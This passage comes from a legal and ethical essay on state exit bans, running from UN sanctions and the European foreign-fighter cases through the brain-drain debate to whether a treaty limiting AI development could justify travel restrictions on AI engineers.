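The Council has also restricted what other countries' experts may do. A 2016 resolution on North Korea requires states to stop their nationals, at home or abroad, from training North Koreans in subjects that could help its nuclear and missile programmes, including nuclear engineering and advanced computer simulation. Even though nuclear weapons were at stake, the Council did not ask other states to keep their physicists at home. A French physicist, for example, may still travel freely but may not teach those subjects to North Koreans.

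The Iran measures lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal. On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process of restoring them, which no other Council member could veto. The sanctions, including travel bans, returned at midnight GMT on 28 September (Nichols, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*, 2025). The restored list names 43 people (Radiance News, *UN Reactivates Sanctions on Iran After Failed Security Council Votes*, 2025). Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025), a law firm's client note, advised that every UN member had to restore the measures in its national law.

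Rudaw (2025), a Kurdish news outlet, reported that Russia and China had tried to delay the sanctions and that Iran's president called the move "unfair, unjust and illegal". Article 103 does not help enforce an order that powerful states regard as invalid. If Russia and China ignore the list, an Iranian missile engineer whom France turns away can still travel to either country.

### Resolution 2178 and foreign fighters

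By 2014, about 13,000 people from over 80 countries had gone abroad to join terrorist groups, according to the Charity & Security Network, an American group that tracks how counter-terrorism rules affect charities. On 24 September that year, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2178 at a summit that President Obama chaired (United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014)).

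The resolution requires states to prevent anyone from recruiting, organizing, transporting or equipping people who travel abroad for terrorism. The US Department of Justice's *Fact Sheet* on the resolution adds that states must stop suspected fighters from entering or crossing their territory and must have laws to prosecute them. All these measures must respect human rights law.

The resolution does not expressly order exit bans. A state could instead try to comply by breaking up recruitment networks and prosecuting people who attempt the journey. An exit ban is useful when the police have good reason to suspect someone but not enough evidence for a trial. But a government that imposes one has chosen that method itself, so it cannot easily use Article 103 to defend the details of the ban.

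France and the United Kingdom had started work on travel restrictions before the Council voted. The French government published its assessment of a bill on exit bans in July 2014, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, announced plans for passport seizures on 1 September. The resolution then gave both measures international support.

### The French exit ban

France could already withdraw passports under a decree of 1792, but French citizens needed only an identity card to travel to Turkey, and from there to Syria. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, cites in its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2015-490 QPC du 14 octobre 2015* (2015) an official count from September 2014 of 351 French citizens or residents with Islamist groups in Syria and another 171 on their way. Of the 184 who had left Syria, 120 were back in France, some of them intending to carry out attacks.

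A law of November 2014 let the interior minister bar a French citizen from leaving the country. The minister must have serious reasons to think that the person plans to travel to take part in terrorism, or to go to an area where terrorist groups operate, in conditions likely to make the person a danger to public safety on return. According to the parliamentary debates, these reasons must rest on specific facts. The law does not cover foreigners, whom the government preferred to deport.

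The minister must give written reasons. The ban takes effect at once, because advance warning would let the person leave first. The person can respond within eight days, with a lawyer if they wish. The ban lasts up to six months, and the minister can renew it after hearing the person again, up to a total of two years. The minister must lift it as soon as the grounds no longer apply.

The ban cancels the passport and identity card of the person, who must hand them over within 24 hours in exchange for a receipt that serves as identification inside France. Leaving or trying to leave carries up to three years in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros. Members of parliament noticed that a citizen with a second nationality might use the other passport to leave.

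A person under a ban can ask an administrative court to annul it, and the court must rule within four months. That is slow for a six-month ban, but an urgent application is much faster. On 21 April 2015, the minister banned a man known as Omar K. from leaving the country. He filed an urgent application on 15 May, and a Paris judge rejected it three days later.

Omar K. then challenged the law itself before the Conseil constitutionnel, which upheld it in October 2015. He argued that a judge should impose such bans, that the grounds were too vague and that court review was too weak. The constitutional court held that a ban restricts movement but is not detention, so a minister may impose it if a judge can review it afterwards. It relied on the law's narrow purpose, defined grounds, time limits and access to courts, and found that the balance between freedom and public order was "not manifestly"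 wrong. This standard is less strict than the Article 12 test, which requires the least intrusive means.

In July 2015 a Paris court had already annulled a ban on a woman whose mother had reported her to the authorities, first for practising a radical form of Islam and then for preparing to go abroad. The judges held that strict religious practice did not show a link to terrorism. Her travel plans were vague, and the minister had no evidence that she was heading for an area where terrorist groups operated.

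In 1993 France's constitutional court upheld a rule that made some foreigners declare their departure and obtain an exit visa, for reasons of national security. The court reasoned that officials had no power to judge whether the trip was a good idea and had to issue the visa once the person had made the declaration, so the rule required notice rather than permission. The kind of travel approval that Chinese AI researchers face would fail that condition, because officials can refuse it.

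### British passport seizures

The United Kingdom chose a much shorter measure. Under the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act of February 2015, police at a port or airport can take the passport of someone they reasonably suspect of leaving to take part in terrorism abroad. A senior officer must approve the seizure. The police can keep the passport for 14 days, which a judge can extend to a total of 30, while officials decide whether to prosecute, take a longer-lasting measure or return the passport.

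At the extension hearing, the judge considers only whether officials are working diligently. To contest the original suspicion, the traveller has to bring a separate case.

A person might not get their passport back after the 30-day limit, because the home secretary can also refuse or cancel a British passport under the royal prerogative, an executive power that does not come from a statute and has no fixed time limit. Losing a passport for 30 days under a precise law would be much easier to defend under the Article 12 test than losing it indefinitely under this vague power.

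Other European states used similar methods. In 2015 Germany introduced a replacement identity card that does not allow its holder to leave the country, and Belgium allowed officials to withdraw identity cards from people they had very serious grounds to suspect of planning to join terrorist groups.

### Sayadi and Vinck v. Belgium

The main rulings on states that cite a Council order in their defence come from an earlier set of sanctions, against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 1472/2006* (2008) concerned Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a Belgian couple with four children who ran a Muslim charity. Belgian prosecutors began investigating them in September 2002. Belgium sent their names to the Council's sanctions committee that November, long before the investigation had produced a result, and the committee listed them in January 2003.

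The listing froze their money and stopped them from travelling. Sayadi had to turn down a job with the Red Crescent in Qatar. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered Belgium to ask for the couple's removal from the list, with a fine of 250 euros for each day of delay. Belgium asked within two weeks, but other members of the sanctions committee blocked the request. That December a court closed the criminal case without charges. Belgium asked again in April 2006, but the couple stayed on the list.

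Belgium argued that it had not violated the Covenant because the Charter required it to obey the Council, Article 103 of the Charter put that duty first, and it had done all it could to undo the listing. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that it could not review the Council's decisions but could review Belgium's actions. It accepted that a duty to obey the Council may justify a restriction on leaving a country, as a measure necessary for national security or public order.

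Belgium's own conduct weakened its case. It had proposed the couple for the sanctions list before hearing them, while other states had not reported employees of the same charity network. By asking for their removal, it had also conceded that the restrictions were no longer needed. The Human Rights Committee found a violation of Article 12 and told Belgium to seek the couple's removal from the list, compensate them and publish its requests for their removal. The sanctions committee removed the couple from the list in July 2009.

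One member, Ivan Shearer, dissented. He thought Belgium had acted in good faith under a superior law, and that it was unreasonable to make Belgium wait three years for an investigation to end when the danger might be imminent. This is a fair objection to the finding about the original listing. It is weaker against the finding that the restrictions were unnecessary by 2008, though by then Belgium could not lift them alone.

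Yuji Iwasawa agreed with the majority but thought it should have dealt with Article 103 directly. He saw no conflict, because Belgium could have obeyed the Council without sending the names so early. Marko Milanovic also criticized the majority's silence in a 2009 article, calling the Views "A Missed Opportunity" in its title.

### Nada v. Switzerland

The European Court of Human Rights case *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) concerned Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian businessman who lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory and a lake. The sanctions committee listed him in November 2001 at the request of the United States, not Switzerland. A resolution adopted two months later required all states to stop listed people from entering or crossing their territory. Switzerland's entry ban therefore kept Nada in the enclave and cut him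 off from the rest of Italy.

The Swiss let him cross at first, but they revoked his border permit in October 2003, after UN monitors complained that he was moving fairly freely. They refused several of his requests to cross to see doctors and lawyers. They twice offered him passes, one for a day and one for two days, but he did not use them because he thought they were too short for a man of his age. A Swiss prosecutor closed the investigation into him in May 2005 after finding the accusations unsubstantiated, but the Swiss authorities apparently did not tell the sanctions committee this until September 2009. By then the United States had also asked for his removal from the list, and the committee removed him three weeks later.

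Switzerland argued that the resolution had left it no choice. France and the United Kingdom, both permanent members of the Council, intervened in Switzerland's support. The European Court normally presumes that the Council does not want states to violate human rights, but it accepted that this resolution was too explicit for the presumption to apply. It still found that Switzerland had "limited but nevertheless real" freedom in carrying out the order. The resolution allowed entry for court proceedings, and the sanctions committee could grant exemptions for medical, humanitarian or religious reasons.

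The Court said a state had to show that it had at least tried to adapt the sanctions to the person's situation, and could not simply cite the Council's order. Switzerland had not helped Nada seek a wider exemption, encouraged Italy to ask for his removal from the sanctions list or promptly reported that the investigation had cleared him. All 17 judges found violations of his rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy. The right to leave was not at issue because Switzerland had not ratified Protocol No. 4.

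The Court then said it did not need to decide whether the Charter ranked above the European Convention. UK Human Rights Blog's *When the UN breach human rights… who wins?* (2012) pointed out that three judges who wrote separately also avoided the question. The judgment is persuasive about the four-year delay and the lack of help, but less so about how far Switzerland could have relaxed the ban itself, since longer trips needed the sanctions committee's consent. If the Swiss had used every exemption and reported promptly, and Nada had still been stuck, the Court would have found it much harder to avoid Article 103.

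### Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland

The European Court of Human Rights' *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) concerned the confiscation of assets, but it matters for travel bans because it addresses what national courts must check. The Council had ordered states to seize the assets of senior officials of Saddam Hussein's government. Its sanctions committee listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi, who the Council said had managed the Iraqi secret services' finances, and a company he ran. Switzerland ordered the confiscation of about 270 million francs. The Swiss Federal Court checked only that Al-Dulimi and the company were on the list and owned the assets.

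The European Court held, by 15 votes to 2, that this was not enough. Unless a resolution clearly rules out judicial review, national courts must be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary, if necessary by examining confidential evidence, but they need not decide whether the sanctions are wise. Because the resolution on Iraq did not mention judicial review, the Court saw no conflict with the Charter and again had no need to apply Article 103.

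Judge Angelika Nussberger objected that this approach, convincing in an earlier case and arguable in *Nada*, went too far here (European Court of Human Rights). Her criticism has some force, because if a Swiss judge found Al-Dulimi's listing arbitrary, Switzerland would have to choose between obeying its judge and obeying the Council. The majority avoided that conflict only by not considering what would follow such a finding.

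Under the three rulings, a government can cite the Council's order in defence of a restriction, but it must answer for names it put forward, use any flexibility the order allows and let a court check for arbitrariness. The rulings do not settle what would happen if a resolution expressly ordered exit bans and barred courts from reviewing them.

Pressure from courts and governments also changed the UN's procedures. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to receive complaints from people on the al-Qaeda list. Scientists on the Iran and North Korea lists cannot use that office. They can send a request to a UN contact point, which has much less power to examine the case against them.

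### What makes the French and British measures defensible

The French ban and the British seizure power both require suspicion about a particular person's plans, which is the main reason they are easier to defend than Russia's bans on people who knew secrets. A court applying the Paris judges' standard to an engineer would require evidence of a plan to help a hostile weapons programme, and expertise alone would not be enough.

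A travel ban suits the threat of foreign fighters better than the leaking of secrets, because someone who wants to fight in Syria has to go there. But a would-be fighter who cannot leave may plan an attack at home instead.

The time limits pressure the authorities to decide what to do. French legislators wanted the two-year limit partly so that bans would not replace prosecution. Mordechai Vanunu's ban in Israel has no such limit and has lasted 22 years.

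Quick access to a judge matters most for people who are wrongly suspected. Omar K. lost his urgent application but got an answer in three days, while Nada waited more than four years after Swiss prosecutors cleared him. French judges still depend heavily on intelligence notes, and even a short ban can make an innocent person lose a job or miss a last visit to a dying parent. These safeguards shorten such mistakes and make them easier to correct, which is a large part of what proportionality requires.

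## Whether a state may morally keep its skilled people at home

Philosophers debate whether a government could ever be morally justified in restricting people from leaving. Their recent debate has mostly been about doctors and nurses who leave poor countries, but the question is much older. In 1868 the US Congress declared that everyone has a natural right to give up their nationality. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Expatriation and duties to compatriots* (2016), doubted that Europeans would agree if this meant people could leave whenever they found it convenient. But he admitted he could not name a generally accepted principle that would set the limits.

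A government may want to keep someone at home because it needs the person's work, as when a hospital would otherwise have no surgeon, or because it fears what the person would do elsewhere, such as build missiles for an aggressor. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask whether the government would be satisfied if the person stayed and opened a bakery. The hospital would still lack a surgeon, but the government would no longer have to worry about the missiles.

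### Brock's case for a year of service

*Debating Brain Drain* (2015), by Gillian Brock and Michael Blake, is about the first reason. Brock thinks a poor country may sometimes require skilled people to serve before they leave, and Blake thinks it may not. In 2001 Ghana lost 500 nurses, more than twice as many as graduated there that year, according to a passage from Brock in Avery Kolers's review, also titled *Debating Brain Drain*. Brock counts three kinds of loss: money (training costs and taxes), services, and people who could build institutions. She thinks the third is the most serious because a country without working institutions cannot treat its people justly.

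Brock argues that a poor but responsible government has to meet its citizens' basic needs, and that it can justify spending scarce tax revenue on a medical student only as an investment in meeting those needs. A student who accepts the training on those terms owes something in return. Brock also thinks gratitude and fair play can create a duty even without a contract.

In a reply to critics, Brock (2016), in *Responsibilities In An Unjust World*, gives conditions that she thinks are jointly enough to justify compulsory service. They include the following:

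- the government is legitimate and makes credible efforts to protect human rights;
- evidence from that country shows a severe shortage that skilled citizens could relieve;
- the government has invested in their training, and the benefits of emigration do not make up for the losses;
- students signed a contract before their training that told them to expect service;
- the service is short, about a year, and does not demand unreasonable sacrifices.

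The last condition depends on where the person lives. Brock thinks it is more reasonable to ask a Xhosa doctor to stay in South Africa after apartheid than it would have been to ask the same doctor in 1986. A doctor who stayed in Syria in 2016 was a hero doing far more than duty required.

Brock answers the objection that liberal states may not conscript people's talents by arguing that they already do so for jury service. Jurors put their jobs and plans aside for as long as a trial lasts because other people's right to a fair trial depends on it. The analogy supports short service, but it is imperfect because compulsory medical service falls on a few people rather than on nearly all competent adults, as jury duty does.

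Brock would not have border guards enforce the contract. Graduates who breached it could still leave, and the state would then pursue them for compensation, much as states cooperate to collect child support across borders. So the main philosophical defence of compulsory service does not extend to exit bans.

### Blake's reply

Blake accepts that it can be a tragedy when doctors leave. But he argues that everyone has a duty to reduce global injustice, and that it is unfair to give a Malawian nurse a larger share of this duty than a dentist in Toronto merely because the nurse was born in Malawi. He also argues that people may end their membership of a state. Carens quotes him in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate* as saying that those who leave may renounce the special claims of justice their compatriots had on them. Jason (2016), in a review of *Debating Brain Drain*, notes that Blake treats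 the right to leave and the right to give up these obligations as separate.

The second right is harder to defend. Someone who moves abroad still has to repay a mortgage, and it is not obvious why a debt for medical school should be different. Leaving can plausibly end a person's future duties as a citizen without cancelling what they already owe. But a debt entitles the creditor to demand money, not to lock up a debtor who offers to pay.

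Blake (2016) also argues, in *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration*, that the state may tax what people earn, because money exists only through social rules, but may not direct what they do with their bodies, including the work they do. He uses an extreme example from the novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and one woman can still bear a child. He thinks it would be wrong to force her to bear one, even if humanity died out as a result.

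*Compulsory Public Service and the Right of Territorial Exit* quotes Blake as saying that delaying someone's exit by even a day is an injustice. Yet according to Kolers, Blake allows an exception in an extreme emergency, if holding people is absolutely necessary to achieve basic liberties, and adds that a government should never announce that it is doing so. That secrecy would be a serious problem, because nobody can challenge a policy the government has not admitted to.

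Carens concludes that Brock and Blake do not disagree on any important issue of principle. That may overstate their agreement, since Blake rejects even a contract requiring one year of service. But they are close on whether a state may stop a surgeon at the airport, because Brock would also let the surgeon leave and would bill them afterward.

### When an emergency could justify restrictions

Anna Stilz asked the underlying question in the title of a 2016 essay, *Is There an Unqualified Right to Leave?* Kieran Oberman (2016) argues in *Emigration in a Time of Cholera* that the right has limits, but that governments will rarely be able to rely on them. In Oberman's view, people need to be able to leave because their friends, jobs, partners and places of worship may be abroad. Oberman holds that a government may restrict this freedom only to prevent severe harm, just as it may quarantine infected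 people or ban a march that would turn into a riot.

Three of Oberman's conditions apply whenever a state restricts a right that is not absolute. The restriction must be necessary, effective and proportionate, with convincing evidence that it is necessary and effective. These conditions closely match the Article 12 test. Two more apply when a state forces some people to help others. The skilled worker must have a duty to assist compatriots, and that duty must require staying in the country. If these conditions are not met, the state is using the worker as a mere tool.

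Many skilled workers have no duty to stay. Oberman's earlier article, *Can Brain Drain Justify Immigration Restrictions?*, gave four reasons that would release someone from such a duty: separation from close family, fear of persecution or violence, severe poverty, and dangerous working conditions. The article was about rich countries refusing entry, but Oberman suggested that similar conditions would apply to exit restrictions. Nurses often have the strongest reasons to leave the countries that most need them. Zambia had only 646 doctors for almost 12 million people, but a nurse there earned $299 a month when a family needed $350 for food alone.

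The evidence on harm is also disputed. *Emigration in a Time of Cholera* requires wide agreement among experts that emigration causes severe harm, and finds no such agreement. Brock answers with research linking doctors' emigration to a 20 per cent increase in adult deaths from AIDS, though she accepts that the effects vary greatly between countries. Even if emigration does harm, forcing people to stay may not help. *Productive justice and compulsory service* (2016) notes that Brock's case also depends on compulsory service reducing the deprivation. A doctor who resents the service and spends the year looking for a job abroad may not reduce it much.

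### Taxing emigrants instead

If a country mainly loses money when a surgeon leaves, it could tax what the surgeon earns abroad. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, after whom this kind of tax is named, set it out with Martin Partington in *Taxing the Brain Drain* (1976). Brock supports such a tax for about five years, again under a contract signed before training. Unlike the Soviet education tax, which people had to pay before they could leave, a tax on later earnings does not keep anyone in the country.

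Oberman notes that the United States already taxes its citizens abroad, and that rich countries could collect the tax for poorer ones. The revenue could pay for replacements, but only if there are any to hire, and some governments are too corrupt to spend the money well. Emigrants might also change citizenship to avoid paying, so the state might need to tax that too.

Philosophers disagree about whether the emigrant must have agreed to the tax. In *Do you have to let it linger?*, Hosein argues against both Brock and Blake that a state may impose the tax without warning, because emigrants remain members of the political community. In a doctoral dissertation, Sam (2021) proposes taxing emigrants first and restricting their exit only as a fallback. That order makes sense for doctors, since a tax achieves part of the aim and leaves them free to go.

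### Why exit controls and repression go together

*Closed Borders* (1987), a history of border controls by the political scientist Alan Dowty, examines why governments restrict movement and what happens when they do. The best-known states with exit controls, the Soviet Union and East Germany, were repressive. The connection between exit controls and repression has at least two explanations.

The first is that repression makes people want to leave. Oberman accepts that East Germany may have needed the Berlin Wall to keep its society functioning, but says the wall was unnecessary because the government could have stopped being repressive instead. He does not rule out that an undemocratic government could meet all his conditions, if it governed competently and restricted only people who lived well. He mentions Vietnam and China as possible examples.

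Blake offers a second explanation, which also applies to democracies. He argues that forced labour, like torture, could be right in some imaginable case, but that officials allowed to decide when such a case has arisen will often decide that one has. The American exit orders of the 1950s fit this worry, since officials used them on students of agriculture as well as on a rocket scientist.

Neither explanation covers the harm that exit restrictions do to people who need asylum. In *Exit Rights, Seamless Borders and the New Carceral State*, Macklin (2024) stresses that these people must first leave their country, and finds that exit restrictions in countries of origin and transit now help European Union members keep migrants away. A democracy can therefore benefit from exit controls without imposing any on its own citizens.

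### The surgeon and the missile engineer

Applying Brock, Blake and Oberman's arguments to weapons experts extends their work, because they were not writing about such experts in this exchange. Suppose a surgeon trained by a poor country at public expense has a job offer in London, and a missile engineer from another country has one from a government that is bombing its neighbour. Both home governments want to stop them from leaving.

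| | Surgeon | Missile engineer |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wants | A year of work | No work on the foreign missiles |
| The duty it relies on | To help compatriots | Not to help kill innocent people |
| Public money spent on training | Central to the case | Beside the point, since a self-taught engineer is as dangerous |
| Payment instead of staying | May work if there are other surgeons to hire | Does not protect the people under the missiles |
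| When the reason ends | After the year of service | When the knowledge or the employer is no longer dangerous |

Most of Blake's objections lose their force in the engineer's case. The duty not to help kill people does not depend on citizenship, so the engineer cannot end it by renouncing citizenship. It is also fair, because it falls on everyone, including the dentist in Toronto. And the government is not demanding labour. Blake would not force a woman to bear a child to save humanity, but since he accepts that other people's freedom limits one's own, it does not follow that he would let an engineer help to destroy it.

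Oberman's two extra conditions also do not apply, because the government is not forcing the engineer to serve anyone. It does not need a contract either, just as a health authority does not need one to quarantine a traveller. The government therefore has to meet fewer conditions to keep the engineer at home than to keep the surgeon.

The remaining three conditions are harder to meet. An infected traveller can spread a disease without meaning to, but the engineer does harm only by choosing to do certain work. If the engineer might teach mathematics abroad instead, the government needs evidence of the actual plan. The restriction also has to work, and while a ban keeps a surgeon available to operate, the engineer may still send designs by email. Brock's service ends after a year, but knowledge of missile guidance can stay dangerous for decades, so a ban that lasted as long as the danger would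 be much more severe.

Preventing harm can also be a reason to let someone leave. If the engineer worked for the government doing the bombing and wanted to move to a peaceful country, leaving would make other people safer. The argument from harm therefore depends on what work a person does and for whom. It supports restricting the engineer's work abroad more directly than it supports an exit ban, which would also stop the engineer from going to a wedding or taking a job at a bicycle factory. A ban is easier to defend if the engineer is about to join the bombing campaign and the home government could not enforce any restrictions after the engineer left.

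An AI researcher who has agreed to build an autonomous weapon for the same aggressor is in much the same position as the missile engineer, but one who improves chatbots for a foreign company is not, even if the same skills might one day contribute to a dangerous system. Any harm from the chatbot work is less direct and less certain, and if the company can easily hire someone equally good, keeping this researcher at home prevents very little of it. Oberman's demand for wide expert agreement would also be difficult to meet. Experts know roughly what a guided missile does to a city, but they disagree about which AI research is dangerous and how dangerous it is.

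Governments will often have both reasons and an incentive to give the more respectable one. A researcher who stays may keep a method from a hostile army and also make a domestic company richer. If officials would object just as much to the researcher leaving the field for an unrelated job, they want the researcher's work, and they need the kind of justification Brock tried to give for doctors. That justification would be weak for AI researchers in a rich country, because the country can raise their pay and its citizens' lives do not depend on having another language model.

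By the bakery test, Soviet officials who dismissed scientists from their jobs were not keeping them in the country for their work. If officials punished people who applied to leave in order to frighten everyone else, as the refusenik Mark Azbel argued, they used those applicants as a means of controlling other people, which Oberman's duty conditions are meant to rule out.

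## Whether a treaty could lawfully require exit bans on AI experts

Nobody has signed a treaty that restricts AI development, but researchers have drafted one in detail, and two members of Congress have introduced a bill that would commit the United States to seeking similar international agreements. Both proposals would restrict what AI experts may work on, but they focus on research and training rather than travel. A government that wanted exit bans would have to add them and reconcile them with the Covenant and its own constitution.

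### What the proposals ask for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they fear it could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²².

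Limits on computing would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the treaty's threshold for monitoring. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as computing.

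Each member would have to prevent prohibited research within its jurisdiction and could not assist such research elsewhere, for example by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The notes to the draft give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. All three countries would have to stop their part of the work.

A national agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalize anyone who did restricted research. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do such research, and the treaty's technical body could monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues also suggest incentives, citing the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which helped keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs.

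The draft's articles on research, verification, whistleblowers and enforcement contain no exit ban, no travel approval and no duty to give notice of a trip. The closest provision is that officials may search people and vehicles leaving a suspected site while they wait up to 24 hours for access to inspect it. Members could also impose visa bans, which restrict entry to a country. As a last resort, they could attack AI hardware in another state, for example with an air strike on a data centre.

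Its rules on whistleblowers would even protect some departures. Members could not restrict people's movement in retaliation for reporting violations, and would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, safe-conduct travel documents and help with transit. An engineer who wants to expose her own government's secret training run may have to leave the country first. If she needed approval to travel, she would have to tell that government her plans.

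The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also calls for international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

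Neither that summary nor the sponsors' press release (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) includes an exit ban, a rule on work abroad or protection for whistleblowers. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States, so an American who built a banned system in another country might escape the penalties unless the bill clearly covered conduct abroad.

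### An engineer with a job offer

Suppose a democracy that is a party to the Covenant joins an AI treaty. One of its citizens is an engineer who has trained frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. She holds no classified secrets and faces no charges. A company in a country that has not joined the treaty offers her a job, and her government fears she will help it build what the treaty forbids.

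National security is a permitted aim under the Article 12 test. Protecting the rights of others probably is too, if the danger is close to what the treaty's supporters believe. It is harder to show that keeping the engineer at home would achieve either aim. In *Bartik* and two later cases, the European Court reasoned that Russia's travel bans did not protect state secrets because people could disclose them without travelling. If the engineer could also disclose what she knows without travelling, an exit ban on her is not an appropriate measure.

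### Practical skill and the argument about leaks

The company wants the engineer's practical skill more than any document. She can tell from small signs that a training run is about to fail, knows which promising results to distrust, and can judge whom to hire. She could not write most of this down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded from written sources alone and that they needed contact with people who had already built one. China gained more from Qian Xuesen's ability to train engineers and run a large programme than from any papers he brought.

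Few people have this kind of skill at the highest level. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. They quote David Luan, who said in 2025, when he headed an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. If Luan was right, one such engineer could matter a great deal to a country that has the chips but nobody who has trained a frontier model.

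But AI work is far easier to do remotely than building lasers. The engineer already trains models by sending commands to a data centre that may be in another time zone. From home, she could watch a foreign team's failing run on a shared screen and talk them through fixing it. That would be slower than sitting beside them, and a new team might trust her less, but it is the kind of contact that Collins's laboratories needed. The example of an employee who operates chips in another country depends on such remote work being possible.

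The engineer's skill may also become less scarce as AI systems take over more of the research, since a foreign company with a good enough model would need her less. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

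The government's best reply is that if the engineer helps the foreign company from home, officials can get a warrant, search her computer and arrest her, but they can do none of this once she has settled in the non-party state. An exit ban would therefore keep her where the state can enforce a prohibition on using her skill, though the ban would not contain that skill by itself.

This reply is good enough to distinguish her from Bartik, who could have disclosed a secret in one letter before anyone noticed, whereas helping to train a model takes months and leaves traces. But the reply only justifies stopping long stays for work, because nobody can pass on years of practice during a three-day conference or a visit to a sick father. A ban on all travel would therefore restrict many trips that pose no such danger.

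### Forbidding the work instead

If an exit ban is useful mainly because it helps enforce a prohibition on certain work, the government could start with the prohibition. A law could forbid citizens to take part in specified AI training or research anywhere in the world. AI experts could then still leave the country for other reasons, such as to teach or get married.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already requires each member to extend its criminal law to prohibited activities by its nationals anywhere, but it does not require members to stop their chemists from leaving the country. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires members to prevent research within their "jurisdiction", which may or may not include citizens living abroad. A clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would make clear that those citizens are covered.

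Such a control on work abroad would restrict her movement much less than an exit ban. Whether it would protect the public equally well depends largely on whether she plans to return. Like the American rule on US persons, it would have the least effect on an engineer who never intends to return, and the non-party state that recruited her is unlikely to extradite her.

Her government would still have some influence over her. It could seize property she left behind and ask other treaty members to arrest her if she visited. If most of the world had joined, she could live safely only in the few countries that had not. The draft treaty would also deny AI chips to those countries, and she could not train a frontier model without chips. The chip controls would be less effective if she found ways to train models with much less computing.

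Controls on work abroad are harder to apply to foreign engineers. If an engineer were a citizen of the non-party state, the country she was leaving would usually have no power to punish her for working at home. An exit ban could prevent that work, but it would also be especially harsh because it would keep her from her own country, as the United States kept Qian from his.

To justify an exit ban, a government has to compare how much the ban and controls on work abroad would each reduce the danger. It might argue that no such control is sufficient when a single defection could lead to human extinction. The Human Rights Committee requires the least intrusive of the measures that "might achieve the desired result", and a rule that stops 95 engineers out of 100 arguably does not achieve that result. But an exit ban would sometimes fail too, since people can work remotely or slip across a border.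 If any remaining risk justified a harsher measure, the government could also restrict engineers' internet access and then their choice of friends.

A government should try restricting the work an engineer may do abroad before it bans her from leaving. To justify an exit ban, it should have to show that she in particular would ignore that restriction. A job offer is not enough evidence, but a signed contract for a prohibited project might be if she has also sold her house and sent messages about avoiding prosecution.

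A treaty would also make it harder to decide when a ban should end. An engineer's experience now goes out of date as methods improve, but if the treaty stopped most of that improvement, her skills would stay current for longer. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, so a ban that lasted as long as her skills were dangerous could cover most of her working life.

### Four measures for the engineer

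The mildest measure would require the engineer to notify a national agency before she travelled, perhaps two weeks ahead, but would let her leave whether or not it replied. Officials could use the time to warn her about prohibited work or look for evidence of a crime. Such a rule would probably pass the Article 12 test if it were precise and the penalty for forgetting were small.

The Human Rights Committee lists demands for an exact travel route, a return ticket or an invitation from the destination among the obstacles that states must justify. The treaty would need none of these. If experts had to report foreign AI jobs, the agency would learn most of what it wanted to know without getting a record of their holidays. The law would also need an exemption for whistleblowers, who could not safely announce their departure.

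The government could go further and require approval for moves to non-party states. This would resemble Taiwan's rule on visits to mainland China, but with a weaker justification. Taiwan restricts travel to one country that threatens it, whereas a list of non-party states would depend on who had signed the treaty. Some small countries with no large data centres might stay out for reasons unrelated to AI, and stopping the engineer from moving to one of them would protect nobody.

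Requiring approval also makes her freedom depend on an official's decision. The Human Rights Committee gives an example of a restriction that would fail the necessity test: requiring a specific permit to travel within a country. The example doesn't cover permits to go abroad, but the Committee's reasoning about necessity applies to them too.

The most defensible exit ban would cover only experts moving to take an AI job in a place where prohibited training was possible. Officials would have to decide within a couple of weeks, approve the move unless they had evidence that the job involved prohibited work, and give reasons that a court could review. Since officials would mainly be assessing the job, the government could instead require a licence to take it, which would restrict the expert less. To justify the ban, the government would have to show that it could not enforce a licence after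 the expert had left.

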